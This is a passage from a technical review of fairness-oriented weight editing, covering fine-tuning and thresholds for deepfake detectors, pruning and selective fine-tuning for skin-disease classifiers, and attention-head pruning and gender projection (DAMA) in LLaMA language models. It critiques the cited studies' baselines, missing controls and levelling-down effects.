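The result for the equalized odds adjustment also looks impossible. The adjustment only changes yes-or-no answers according to a person's group and uses no new information about the photograph. If it starts from the unedited network's answers, it cannot raise balanced accuracy from 53% to 98% unless that network was wrong about nearly everyone in one group. The true answers may have leaked into the calculation.

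The unedited smile detectors were barely better than guessing, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. Adversarial fine-tuning trains on correct answers, and the algorithm as printed updates every weight, including those frozen in the first round of training. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network might have raised accuracy just as much, but the study does not include that comparison.

### Stepping towards a larger gap before correcting it

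Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*, run a much larger test on deepfake detectors. They fine-tune a trained detector with a penalty on the gap between groups, then set a separate decision threshold for each group.

Let Δ(w) be the gap for a detector with weights w. Here it is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages of the predicted probability of being fake, taken over real images only. It is a smooth stand-in for the gap in false-positive rates. Each training step has two parts. The first takes a small step in the direction that increases the gap fastest:

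ŵ = w + ρ∇Δ(w)/‖∇Δ(w)‖

The second computes the gradient of the loss plus the gap at ŵ, but applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇[L(ŵ) + λΔ(ŵ)]

L is the prediction loss, and ρ, η and λ are chosen numbers. To a first approximation, Δ(ŵ) = Δ(w) + ρ‖∇Δ(w)‖. The penalty therefore applies to both the gap and how steeply it rises nearby, which favours weights whose gap stays small when they change slightly. Jiang and colleagues introduced the two-part step in 2023 with a statistical parity gap, which averages over all images, real and fake.

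The full method finally gives each group the threshold that maximises its Youden index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Applying these thresholds requires knowing the group of every person whose image the detector checks, so the full method loses a main advantage of editing weights. The fine-tuned detector also works with a single threshold, however.

### Results on four detectors

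Ezeakunne and colleagues tested the method on AI-Face v2, a benchmark of real and generated faces with 329,309 test images. They divided the faces into six groups by gender and by light, medium or dark skin. They then calculated the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group true-positive rates, and between the highest and lowest group false-positive rates. The gap in the table is the larger of these two differences. DAG-FDD and PG-FDD are detectors that their developers had already trained for fairness.

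| Detector | Published baseline | Group thresholds only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.5 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| DAG-FDD | 12.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| PG-FDD | 9.6 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The full method cut the gap by 38% to 70%. Accuracy rose from 94.2–96.3% to 96.4–99.1%, and AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake image above a random real one, rose from 98.6–99.2% to 99.5–99.9%.

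Ezeakunne and colleagues write that the group thresholds add further gains, but the thresholds helped with this gap only in EfficientNet-B4. They more than doubled the gap that fine-tuning had left in Xception, widened it in DAG-FDD, and made almost no difference in PG-FDD. Choosing the best threshold for each group separately does not necessarily give the groups similar error rates. For those three detectors, fine-tuning alone works as well or better for reducing this gap, and it does not require knowing anyone's group afterwards. For EfficientNet-B4, group thresholds alone left a smaller gap than fine-tuning alone.

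The method beats 12 published detectors on 18 of 21 measures, counting the better of two edited detectors on each measure. By itself, the edited Xception wins on 16 and the edited DAG-FDD on 17. The edited Xception has a larger six-group gap than UnivFD, an unedited detector with a gap of 6.1.

### The baselines used a different threshold

Ezeakunne and colleagues took the baseline figures from the benchmark's publication. They scored their fine-tuned detectors at the threshold that maximises the Youden index across all groups combined, before adding the group thresholds. The published figures show that the baselines cannot have been scored this way.

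The unedited Xception has an equal error rate of 5.15%, which means that at some threshold its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5.15%. Its Youden index at that threshold is 1 − 2 × 0.0515 = 0.897. But the published false-positive rate is 12.96%, so the index at the published threshold cannot exceed 0.870, even if the detector catches every fake. The published threshold therefore does not maximize the Youden index. The same calculation gives the same result for the other three detectors.

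A new threshold alone could therefore have produced part of the improvement. The full method cut overall false-positive rates by 78% to 92%, but moving the unedited Xception to its equal-error threshold would cut its rate by 60%. Group thresholds on the unedited detectors are a better baseline for the gap, since they use the same rule as the full method. Against this baseline, the full method narrowed the gap by 11% to 52% instead of 38% to 70%.

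Fine-tuning still lowered the equal error rate by between 48% and 81%, which adjusting thresholds cannot do because that rate does not depend on the threshold chosen. The edited detectors are therefore better at telling real faces from fake ones, but it is harder to know whether the fairness penalty contributed to the improvement.

### The missing control of ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning ran for 15 rounds on up to 270,000 images each, drawn so that all six groups appeared regularly. For Xception, this came to about 4 million images, or three passes through the benchmark's 1.3 million training images. Fine-tuning took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Ezeakunne and colleagues compare 39 minutes per round favourably with the 75 minutes per round of Xception's original training, but each fine-tuning round covers only part of the data, and the time spent fine-tuning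 is in addition to the original training.

The paper does not report the obvious control, which is ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps on the same balanced samples, without the penalty or the step towards a larger gap. Extra training could reduce errors of every kind, which would leave less room for differences between groups and so narrow the gap without any fairness goal. The paper also does not test the penalty without the step towards a larger gap, so the value of that step is unknown.

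To compare two penalties, they repeated the fine-tuning with the original statistical parity gap as the penalty, using one seed for each detector. The table shows the results before they applied the group thresholds.

| Detector | Gap before | Parity penalty: gap, AUC | False-positive penalty: gap, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.51 | 5.63, 99.89% | 3.01, 99.85% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.59 | 13.75, 99.52% | 11.88, 99.47% |
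| DAG-FDD | 12.18 | 3.10, 99.87% | 3.32, 99.91% |
| PG-FDD | 9.58 | 14.55, 99.86% | 4.13, 99.80% |

AUC is nearly the same under both penalties, even for PG-FDD, where one penalty widened the gap and the other narrowed it, so the gain in AUC probably comes from the additional training rather than the choice of fairness goal. Some difference between the two runs did affect the gap, at least in PG-FDD.

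### Which gap to penalise

Ezeakunne and colleagues conclude that the parity penalty is unreliable. It helped Xception and DAG-FDD but made PG-FDD worse. They call its effect on EfficientNet-B4 roughly flat, though that model's gap fell by 22%. The false-positive penalty narrowed the gap in all four models.

The parity penalty is likely to cause trouble because, as with the lender's approval rates, equal error rates do not give equal flagging rates when the groups' shares of fakes differ. For a nearly perfect detector, the flagging rates differ by almost as much as the shares of fakes do. The edited Xception and DAG-FDD flag some groups 12 to 14 percentage points more often than others while making very few errors. A parity penalty penalizes that difference, which pushes the detector to make mistakes. Averaging over only the real images avoids this conflict.

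The evidence is weaker than the argument, partly because the two runs differ in more than the penalty. Only the false-positive version gives rare groups more weight in the prediction loss. PG-FDD's gap under the parity penalty also swung between roughly 3 and 55 percentage points from one round to the next, without settling. The 14.55 in the table comes from a single round, and stopping at another could have made the penalty look much better or much worse. This instability is a better reason to avoid the parity penalty than that figure is.

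### When group thresholds are enough

Group thresholds alone did better than fine-tuning alone on EfficientNet-B4, and theory suggests that this should not be rare. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, set out the known result for statistical parity. If a model's scores are the true probabilities of the outcome, the most accurate decisions that meet a given limit on the gap come from the thresholds

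½ + t/(2p_A) for group A and ½ − t/(2p_B) for group B

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population and t is just large enough to meet the limit.

Approving an applicant with a 30% chance of repaying, instead of refusing, lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At a 50% chance, the expected number doesn't change. Suppose group A is 80% of applicants, group B is 20%, and t is 0.08. The thresholds are then 0.55 for group A and 0.30 for group B. Changing a decision at the threshold loses 0.1 expected correct decisions in group A and 0.4 in group B, but moving group A's approval rate by one point takes four times as many changed decisions. Narrowing the gap by one point therefore loses the same number of correct decisions in either group, so no other mix of changes would narrow it as much with a smaller loss.

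When scores are accurate and groups are known, no weight edit can do better on parity than setting a separate threshold for each group. An edit can still do better if it improves poor scores or if, as in regression, the person's group is unknown. For equalized odds, however, Sakata and Fukuchi cite an earlier proof that adjusting outputs can fall short of the best achievable accuracy.

Their own method trains a network so that its internal representations of people lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, where changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly. The owner can then tighten or loosen the limit on disparity by moving thresholds, without retraining. They report trade-offs at least as good as those of methods that change the training. The method doesn't help an owner who already has a trained network and cannot train another.

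### Fair-FLIP and group thresholds in an outside test

Thresholds that are best in theory can fail when the groups are small. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell tested several corrections on two detectors with 14 groups, formed from two genders and seven ethnicities predicted by a classifier. One of the corrections was Fair-FLIP, the formula that rescales last-layer weights. The gap below is the sum of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

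| Method | MobileNetV3: accuracy, gap | Groups no worse off | Xception: accuracy, gap | Groups no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9%, 0.216 | | 94.9%, 0.207 | |
| Fair-FLIP | 93.0%, 0.206 | 11 of 14 | 94.9%, 0.194 | 9 of 14 |
| Group thresholds | 91.9%, 0.285 | 6 of 14 | 92.7%, 0.608 | 2 of 14 |
| Face-Feature Tuning | 95.8%, 0.203 | 14 of 14 | 95.6%, 0.203 | 13 of 14 |
| DAG-FDD, trained anew | 95.9%, 0.168 | 14 of 14 | 97.1%, 0.152 | 14 of 14 |

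Fair-FLIP reduced overall accuracy very little, but it narrowed the gap by only 4% and 7%, and some groups lost accuracy. One possible explanation is that its formula is based on how much features vary between groups, regardless of why they vary. If one group's images include more fakes, the features that help detect fakes will vary between groups, and Fair-FLIP will shrink their weights.

Group thresholds did much worse. Brown and Russell chose them to maximize the accuracy of the worst-served group, but on Xception that accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.0%, and 12 of the 14 groups became worse off. This probably happened because some groups had too few examples to set a threshold reliably. A weight edit that uses all the groups' data together is less prone to this problem.

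Face-Feature Tuning, the paper's own method, trains a small network, without group labels, to correct the detector's score using a numerical description of the face. It raised accuracy in nearly every group, but on Xception it narrowed the gap no more than Fair-FLIP did. Like FYC, it learns from additional examples with correct answers, so part of its benefit may come from the extra training. Retraining with a fairness goal left the smallest gap for both detectors.

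On a type of fake that the detectors had not seen in training, the unedited detectors were right less than half the time. Fair-FLIP widened the gap for Xception and narrowed it slightly for MobileNetV3, but the gaps mean little when the detectors are this inaccurate. Ezeakunne and colleagues did not test Fair-FLIP on AI-Face v2, so no experiment compares it directly with FYC.

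## Deleting weights to narrow gaps in skin disease diagnosis

Fair-FLIP shrinks some of a network's weights. Pruning, a more drastic edit, sets weights to zero. Engineers routinely use it to make networks smaller and faster. *FairPrune* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) selects the weights to prune so that a diagnostic network's results differ less between groups of patients.

### Ordinary pruning and group gaps

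Pruning without regard to demographic groups can widen the gaps between them. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) tested a speech recogniser that joins an audio network to a language model. They deleted the audio network's top layers two at a time, each time retraining the small component that connects the two parts.

Deleting two of the 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Deleting eight layers raised the rate to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, widening the gap between them from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates hardly changed, from 1.99 to 1.92, so whether the disparity grew depends partly on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. On a second set of English recordings, the gap between South Asian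 and US accents grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, while the ratio stayed near 1.4.

Each figure comes from a single training run. The earlier research that Kolluri and colleagues review is also mixed, and it includes a finding that moderate pruning of image classifiers does not necessarily increase bias.

### Scoring weights by their value to each group

FairPrune estimates how much each group would lose if a weight θ were zero. To second order, the change in a group's loss is

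ΔE ≈ −gθ + ½hθ²

where g is the slope of that group's loss with respect to the weight and h is the curvature, the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. Wu and colleagues assume that training has reached a minimum, so they drop the first term. They also ignore interactions between weights. The remaining term, ½hθ², is the weight's saliency. The score combines the two groups' saliencies:

s = ½θ²(h_worse − βh_better)

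The method deletes the weights with the lowest scores. The number β sets how strongly damage to the better-served group counts in favour of deleting a weight. The table ranks four invented weights with β = 1/3.

| Weight | θ | Curvature, worse-served | Curvature, better-served | Loss added, worse-served | Loss added, better-served | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.80 | −0.40 |
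| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D | 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

FairPrune deletes weight A first. Ordinary pruning, which adds the two groups' losses, would delete B first and A last. Deleting A raises the better-served group's loss by 1.6 more than the other group's, and lowers neither group's loss. With β = 0.1, FairPrune would delete B first.

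FairPrune cannot detect deletions that would lower one group's loss, because it drops the slope term. Training brings the slope of the combined loss to zero, but the two groups' slopes can still be nonzero if they cancel out. If the worse-served group's slope is positive for a positive weight, deleting that weight may lower that group's loss. The omission matters less in a network that fits nearly all its training images, because both slopes are then small.

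The method averages the scores over several hundred small batches from each group, deletes 5% or 10% of the weights, and repeats. It involves no fine-tuning.

### Results by skin tone and gender

Wu and colleagues tested FairPrune on two collections of skin images, using VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. Fitzpatrick-17k has 16,577 images of 114 conditions, which they divided into lighter and darker skin. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories, which they divided by gender. They deleted 35% of the weights for Fitzpatrick-17k and 50% for ISIC 2019.

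In the table, precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that are right, and recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of cases it identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Each cell gives the figure before and after the edit.

| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, darker skin | 56.3%, 56.7% | 58.1%, 51.9% | 54.6%, 50.7% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, lighter skin | 48.2%, 49.6% | 49.5%, 47.7% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
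| ISIC 2019, women | 75.8%, 75.4% | 73.3%, 67.4% | 74.4%, 70.7% |
| ISIC 2019, men | 76.6%, 76.2% | 68.4%, 67.5% | 71.6%, 71.0% |

The recall gap halved on Fitzpatrick-17k and nearly disappeared on ISIC 2019. Recall and F1 fell in all four groups, and the gaps narrowed because recall fell more in the groups where it had been higher. Ordinary pruning of the same share of weights had little effect on average recall. It narrowed the gap slightly on Fitzpatrick-17k (from 8.6 to 7.6 points) and widened it slightly on ISIC 2019 (from 4.9 to 5.6).

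Wu and colleagues also use a measure that compares true-positive rates for each diagnosis. They define it as a sum over diagnoses, but the figures make sense only as an average. The measure fell from 0.361 to 0.330 on Fitzpatrick-17k and from 0.050 to 0.021 on ISIC 2019. Their equalized odds measure fell by 9% on the first dataset and 48% on the second.

The Fitzpatrick-17k figures are very noisy. The test set has about 29 images per condition, perhaps ten of them showing darker skin, so a model with identical true rates in both groups could still show an average difference of around 0.15.

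Averaged over the two skin-tone groups, precision rose from 52.3% to 53.1% while recall fell from 53.8% to 49.8%. A model can therefore improve on precision while missing more disease. Later work has nevertheless adopted average precision as its main accuracy measure, including *FairCompressAgent* (2026), which cites FairPrune as a precedent.

*FairLRF* re-tested FairPrune and found that it did not change the gaps on CelebA but narrowed the true-positive gap on Fitzpatrick-17k by about 9%.

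### The case against levelling down in medicine

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that levelling down may breach doctors' duty not to harm patients. A hospital that switches from the unedited network to the edited one will miss cases in both groups that it could have caught. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly object to equality that helps nobody.

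On Fitzpatrick-17k, most of the loss in accuracy falls on patients with darker skin, for whom other diagnostic models often perform worse. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) defends algorithms that perform better for traditionally disadvantaged patients, as long as the final decisions clinicians make with them are fair. On that view, the original gap may not have needed closing.

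One reply is that equality matters in itself. An institution that knowingly gives one group worse care may wrong that group, even if equal care would bring it no medical benefit. This shows at most that levelling down is good in one respect, which is a weak reason to miss treatable disease. A better reply is that a small loss for the better-served group could be acceptable if it makes possible a larger gain for the other, as when a clinic with a fixed number of specialist appointments moves some from one group to another.

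FairPrune's results show no such gain, apart from a small rise in precision that did not offset the lost recall in F1. *FairLRF*, which uses the same score to delete parts of a factored weight matrix, did produce one. Its precision on Fitzpatrick-17k rose from 50.3% to 59.9% for lighter skin and fell from 57.1% to 53.9% for darker skin. This traded precision between the groups and reversed which one had the higher precision.

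The opposite mistake is to judge only by the ratio between groups' error rates, and so reject a change that helps every group but helps one more. When Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their unpruned speech recogniser, every group's error rate fell, but the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' rates rose from 1.99 to 2.20.

Whether a network can do better for the worse-served group depends on what causes the gap. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work by Petersen, Holm and colleagues lists causes including noisier measurements, harder diagnostic tasks and biased selection of patients. If the gap exists because the worse-served group's images lack information, deleting weights cannot supply it, and an edit can close the gap only by making the other group's results worse.

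### Deleting whole channels

A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each a map of where one visual pattern appears in the image. In *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, Kong, Chiu and colleagues (2024) delete channels that separate the demographic groups most clearly.

For each image, the method compares one channel's map with that channel's maps for the other images in the batch. The closeness of two maps m and m′ is exp(−‖m − m′‖²/T), where T is a chosen number. The method adds up the closeness to images from the same group, divides by the total closeness to all the other images, and takes minus the logarithm. A low average across images means that the channel's maps cluster by group. The method deletes the 2% of channels with the lowest averages in the last convolutional layer, fine-tunes the network on its training data, and repeats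 until accuracy drops too far or the gap stops shrinking.

In their main test, Kong and colleagues applied three rounds of this procedure to networks that had already been edited with FairPrune. The table compares the final networks with the original ones, which were a VGG-11 for Fitzpatrick-17k and a ResNet-18 for ISIC 2019.

| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, darker skin | 56.3%, 56.8% | 58.1%, 57.6% | 54.6%, 54.7% |
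| Fitzpatrick-17k, lighter skin | 48.2%, 49.9% | 49.5%, 50.4% | 47.3%, 49.2% |
| ISIC 2019, women | 79.3%, 78.7% | 72.1%, 70.1% | 74.6%, 73.6% |
| ISIC 2019, men | 73.1%, 76.5% | 72.5%, 71.2% | 72.3%, 73.5% |

On Fitzpatrick-17k, the worse-served group gained and the other lost almost nothing. The average difference in true-positive rates fell from 0.361 to 0.278, and the equalized odds measure fell from 0.182 to 0.139. This is the best result for pruning in these tests, but the fine-tuning may account for much of the improvement. The main comparison doesn't include a model that was fine-tuned the same way without deleting channels.

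On ISIC 2019, the two measures of disparity fell from 0.044 to 0.015 and from 0.022 to 0.006. Recall fell for both women and men, so by that measure this was levelling down again, but F1 rose for men by about as much as it fell for women.

Kong and colleagues rank methods by the relative change in F1 plus the relative reduction in disparity. By this standard, FairPrune improved the Fitzpatrick-17k network, because F1 fell by 5.3% while the difference in true-positive rates fell by 8.6%. Levelling down therefore counts as an improvement whenever the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than F1 does.

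### Choosing weights to fine-tune instead of delete

Xue, Yan and colleagues (2024) argue in *BMFT* that pruning removes useful information along with bias, because the same weights often carry both. Their method uses a similar importance estimate to choose which weights to train further.

For each weight, BMFT approximates the curvature of the prediction loss by averaging its squared gradient, and does the same for a smooth measure of the equalized odds gap. It selects the half of the weights with the highest ratio of gap curvature to loss curvature and fine-tunes only those. It then resets the last layer to zero and retrains it with a penalty on the gap. This takes five passes through a few thousand outside images, balanced by group, compared with 50 passes for the original training.

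Xue and colleagues trained networks to separate malignant from benign skin lesions and tested them on images from other sources. On Fitzpatrick-17k, BMFT cut a ResNet-50's equalized odds gap from 0.175 to 0.006 and raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 86.5%. However, 87.0% of those images are benign, so calling every lesion benign would give slightly higher accuracy and a gap of zero. The edited network may therefore flag very few cancers. It got better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones, since its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose from 0.521 to 0.637. On another collection, PAD-UFES-20, the gap widened for both skin tone and gender.

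The choice of weights seems to matter. On the DDI collection, fine-tuning randomly selected weights gave an AUC of 0.581 and a gap of 0.119, compared with 0.736 and 0.075 for the weights BMFT selected.

The same team later ran a more careful test in *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the yes-or-no selection with a multiplier between 0 and 1 that scales each weight's training steps, and reset only part of the last layer. They averaged results over five training splits. Each cell gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, followed by the equalized odds gap.

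| Test images and groups | Unedited | FairPrune | BMFT | SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.586, 0.159 | 0.560, 0.120 | 0.651, 0.114 | 0.668, 0.096 |
| DDI, skin tone | 0.601, 0.113 | 0.564, 0.119 | 0.610, 0.094 | 0.625, 0.064 |
| Atlas, gender | 0.788, 0.031 | 0.691, 0.018 | 0.787, 0.014 | 0.789, 0.010 |
| PAD-UFES-20, gender | 0.717, 0.036 | 0.619, 0.055 | 0.727, 0.032 | 0.728, 0.031 |

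FairPrune lowered AUC on all four collections and narrowed the gap on only two. BMFT had nearly eliminated the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k, but this time reduced it by only 28%. SWiFT did better and did not lower AUC on any collection.

Yan and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on the same balanced images, a control that the FYC tests on deepfake detectors lacked. It left the Fitzpatrick-17k results almost unchanged (0.586 and 0.160), so extra training alone does not explain SWiFT's improvement there. But their main results give one AUC for all patients together, so they cannot rule out that performance fell for one group.

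### Removing attention heads from language models

Language models contain attention heads, components that pass information between words in a text. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of heads whose removal reduces gender bias.

They measure bias by prompting the model about people of different gender identities and scoring the toxicity of its continuations. They then add up how far each subgroup's average toxicity is from the overall average. To check that the model still works, they track perplexity, which is low when the model predicts real text well.

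An earlier method, FASP, tests heads one at a time, so it misses the effects of removing heads in combination. Testing combinations directly is too slow, since one measurement on Llama 2 takes about 13 minutes. Dasu and colleagues therefore measure tens of thousands of random combinations and train two small networks to predict bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads. They then search the combinations with simulated annealing, which removes or restores one head at a time. The search keeps every change that lowers a weighted sum of predicted bias and perplexity. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the sum, but does so less often as it goes on.

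The table gives bias and perplexity before and after the edit, and then the best result from removing heads at random.

| Model | Bias | Perplexity | Random removal: bias, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428, 0.288 | 65.3, 74.9 | 0.333, 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402, 0.255 | 43.6, 52.1 | 0.292, 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399, 0.241 | 35.6, 41.9 | 0.168, 54 million |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435, 0.285 | 17.4, 18.5 | 0.406, 17.4 |
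| GPT-J 6B | 0.446, 0.264 | 11.7, 13.2 | 0.379, 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400, 0.316 | 6.8, 7.2 | 0.377, 9.5 |

The edit cut bias by 21% to 41% and raised perplexity by 6% to 20%. It beat FASP on both measures in four of the six models. On Llama 2, FASP reduced bias to 0.342 without raising perplexity, which some owners would prefer. Collecting the measurements for Llama 2 and training the predictors took about 1,900 GPU hours.

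Dasu and colleagues point out that meaningless text scores low on bias. The randomly pruned GPT-Neo 125M is an extreme case, with the lowest bias in the table and a perplexity in the millions. Even in GPT-2, random removal reduced bias three quarters as much as the search did, with somewhat higher perplexity.

Removing heads to reduce gender bias also reduced measured bias by race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. The pruned models may treat these groups more evenly, or they may write blander text about everyone. Average toxicity for each subgroup before and after the edit would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results combine the subgroups into one number.

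## Projecting gender out of language model weights

Attention Pruning removes whole heads from a language model. A narrower edit keeps every component but stops some layers from producing outputs along directions that encode gender. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) introduced one such edit, DAMA, in *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation* and tested it on LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available language models.

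DAMA changes a language model's feed-forward layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. Attention heads and feed-forward layers alternately add to these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector. For each token separately, a feed-forward layer expands the running vector into a longer activation u, multiplies u by an output matrix W, and adds the result Wu to the running vector. DAMA changes only W, in roughly a quarter of the layers.

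### Finding the layers that carry the stereotype

Limisiewicz and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and measured y, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". In an older dataset, each profession has two scores from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The factual score x_f reflects the word's meaning, so it is 0 for "lifeguard" but high for "waiter". The stereotype score x_s reflects common associations and is 0.6 for "lifeguard". They then fitted the line

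y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

The coefficient a_s measures how strongly the model's pronouns follow stereotypes, and a_f measures how strongly they follow the word's actual meaning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a_s was 0.235 and a_f was 0.320.

Causal tracing then looks for the layers responsible:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record each layer's output.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the profession's tokens, which hides the profession from the model.
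3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one feed-forward layer's recorded output at one token, and measure y.

If restoring a layer's output makes y depend on the stereotype score again, that layer carries the stereotype. In the 7B model, this happened in layers 0–5 at the profession's tokens and in layers 18–25 at the prompt's last token. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose to edit around the second group of layers because it seemed to carry less information about factual gender. The model's last few layers slightly counteracted the stereotype, and editing the final two made both bias and perplexity worse.

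### Estimating the directions and projecting them out

For each chosen layer, DAMA uses gradient descent to find an output vector that would make the model continue the prompt with "he". It does the same for "she" and "they", with a penalty for disturbing the model's other predictions. Partial least squares, a regression method for large sets of correlated variables, then finds the directions in the layer's real outputs Wu that vary most closely with these target vectors. With the first d directions as the columns of a matrix B, the edit is

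P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ and W′ = PW

The edited model has the same size and speed as the original. In the 7B model, DAMA removes 256 of the 4,096 output dimensions in each of nine layers. In the 65B model, it removes 2,048 of 8,192 in each of 20 layers.

The accompanying theorem concerns a layer that should turn inputs U into target outputs V without producing anything in a forbidden subspace. Among all such matrices, the one that minimises ‖W′U − V‖² is

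W′ = P V Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹

The proof splits V into a part inside the forbidden subspace and a part outside it. No permitted matrix can reproduce the first part, so that part adds a fixed error. Ordinary least squares fits the second part.

This formula reduces to PW only if the trained matrix W already equals VUᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹, the unconstrained least-squares solution. Limisiewicz and colleagues assume that it does because training uses gradient descent. This is doubtful, because training minimises the error in predicting the next token across all kinds of text and never fits this layer to the targets V, which DAMA computes afterwards from prompts about professions.

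A weaker justification does not require this assumption. For any input u, PWu is the closest vector to the old output Wu that has no component in the forbidden subspace. Since this holds for every input, replacing W with PW makes the smallest change to the layer's outputs that removes this component. This constraint is stricter than the one in the least-change edit for group means, which only requires removing a correlation with gender. Neither justification establishes that the subspace contains only gender, and the edit does not remove what attention heads and earlier layers have already added to the running vector.

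### Results on the 2023 LLaMA models

The table gives each figure before and after the edit. WinoBias is a set of sentences that each mention two professions and a pronoun, and the model must identify which profession the pronoun refers to. The gap is the accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes minus the accuracy on those that contradict them, in percentage points. ARC-Easy contains school science questions.

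| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235, −0.005 | 0.320, 0.038 | 40.3, 31.5 | 26.1, 28.9 | 69.1%, 68.3% |
| 13B | 0.270, 0.148 | 0.351, 0.222 | 35.7, 31.1 | 19.8, 21.0 | 70.6%, 70.3% |
| 30B | 0.265, 0.105 | 0.343, 0.172 | 36.0, 26.7 | 20.5, 19.6 | 72.9%, 71.6% |
| 65B | 0.249, 0.185 | 0.316, 0.251 | 35.7, 27.2 | 19.5, 20.1 | 73.9%, 67.7% |

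In the 7B model, the edit removed almost all of the stereotype from these prompts, but it also removed most of the factual gender. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%. Limisiewicz and colleagues had tried to prevent this by leaving words with a factual gender out of the edit data. In the larger models, the percentage drop in the factual coefficient was about four fifths as large as the drop in the stereotype coefficient.

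Both coefficients also shrink if the model produces fewer pronouns. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" fell from 39% to 5%, while that of "he" rose from 4% to 5%. The two became more balanced, but their combined probability fell from 43% to 10%.

Half the sentences in WinoBias fit gender stereotypes and half break them, so the accuracy on each kind can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the gap. In the 30B model, accuracy fell from 89% to 77% on sentences that fit stereotypes and from 53% to 50% on those that break them. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell on both kinds, but further on the first. The same happened in the 13B model. In the 7B and 65B models, accuracy rose by two to three points on sentences that break stereotypes and fell by about six on the others.

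The 65B model lost 6.2 points on ARC-Easy and 4 on the harder ARC-Challenge, contrary to Limisiewicz and colleagues' claim that the larger models' general performance did not deteriorate. Yet the edit reduced the model's stereotype coefficient by only a quarter. Removing so many dimensions may have caused the losses. The 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, stayed near 30%, but guessing scores 25%, so it could not fall much further.

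### Comparison with MEMIT and LoRA

They also compared DAMA with two other ways of changing the same layers. MEMIT was designed to edit many individual facts in a model at once. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning. With both methods, the goal was to make the model predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each prompt.

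The comparison includes StereoSet, a test that offers several completions for a sentence, such as "soft", "determined" or "fish" for "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped completion a higher probability than the one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A separate language modelling score measures how often the model gives sensible completions a higher probability than the meaningless one.

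| Method, 7B model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap | StereoSet stereotype score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.320 | 40.3 | 71.9 | 26.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 31.5 | 69.3 | 28.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 40.5 | 72.0 | 26.1 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 51.1 |

MEMIT had little effect, probably because it changes the model's response only to the professions in the edit data. LoRA kept much more factual gender than DAMA and did best on StereoSet, but it nearly doubled perplexity and cut accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, from 57.2% to 45.6%. LoRA was trained to choose pronouns at random, which is a crude goal, so its results are weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

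### Linear concept removal

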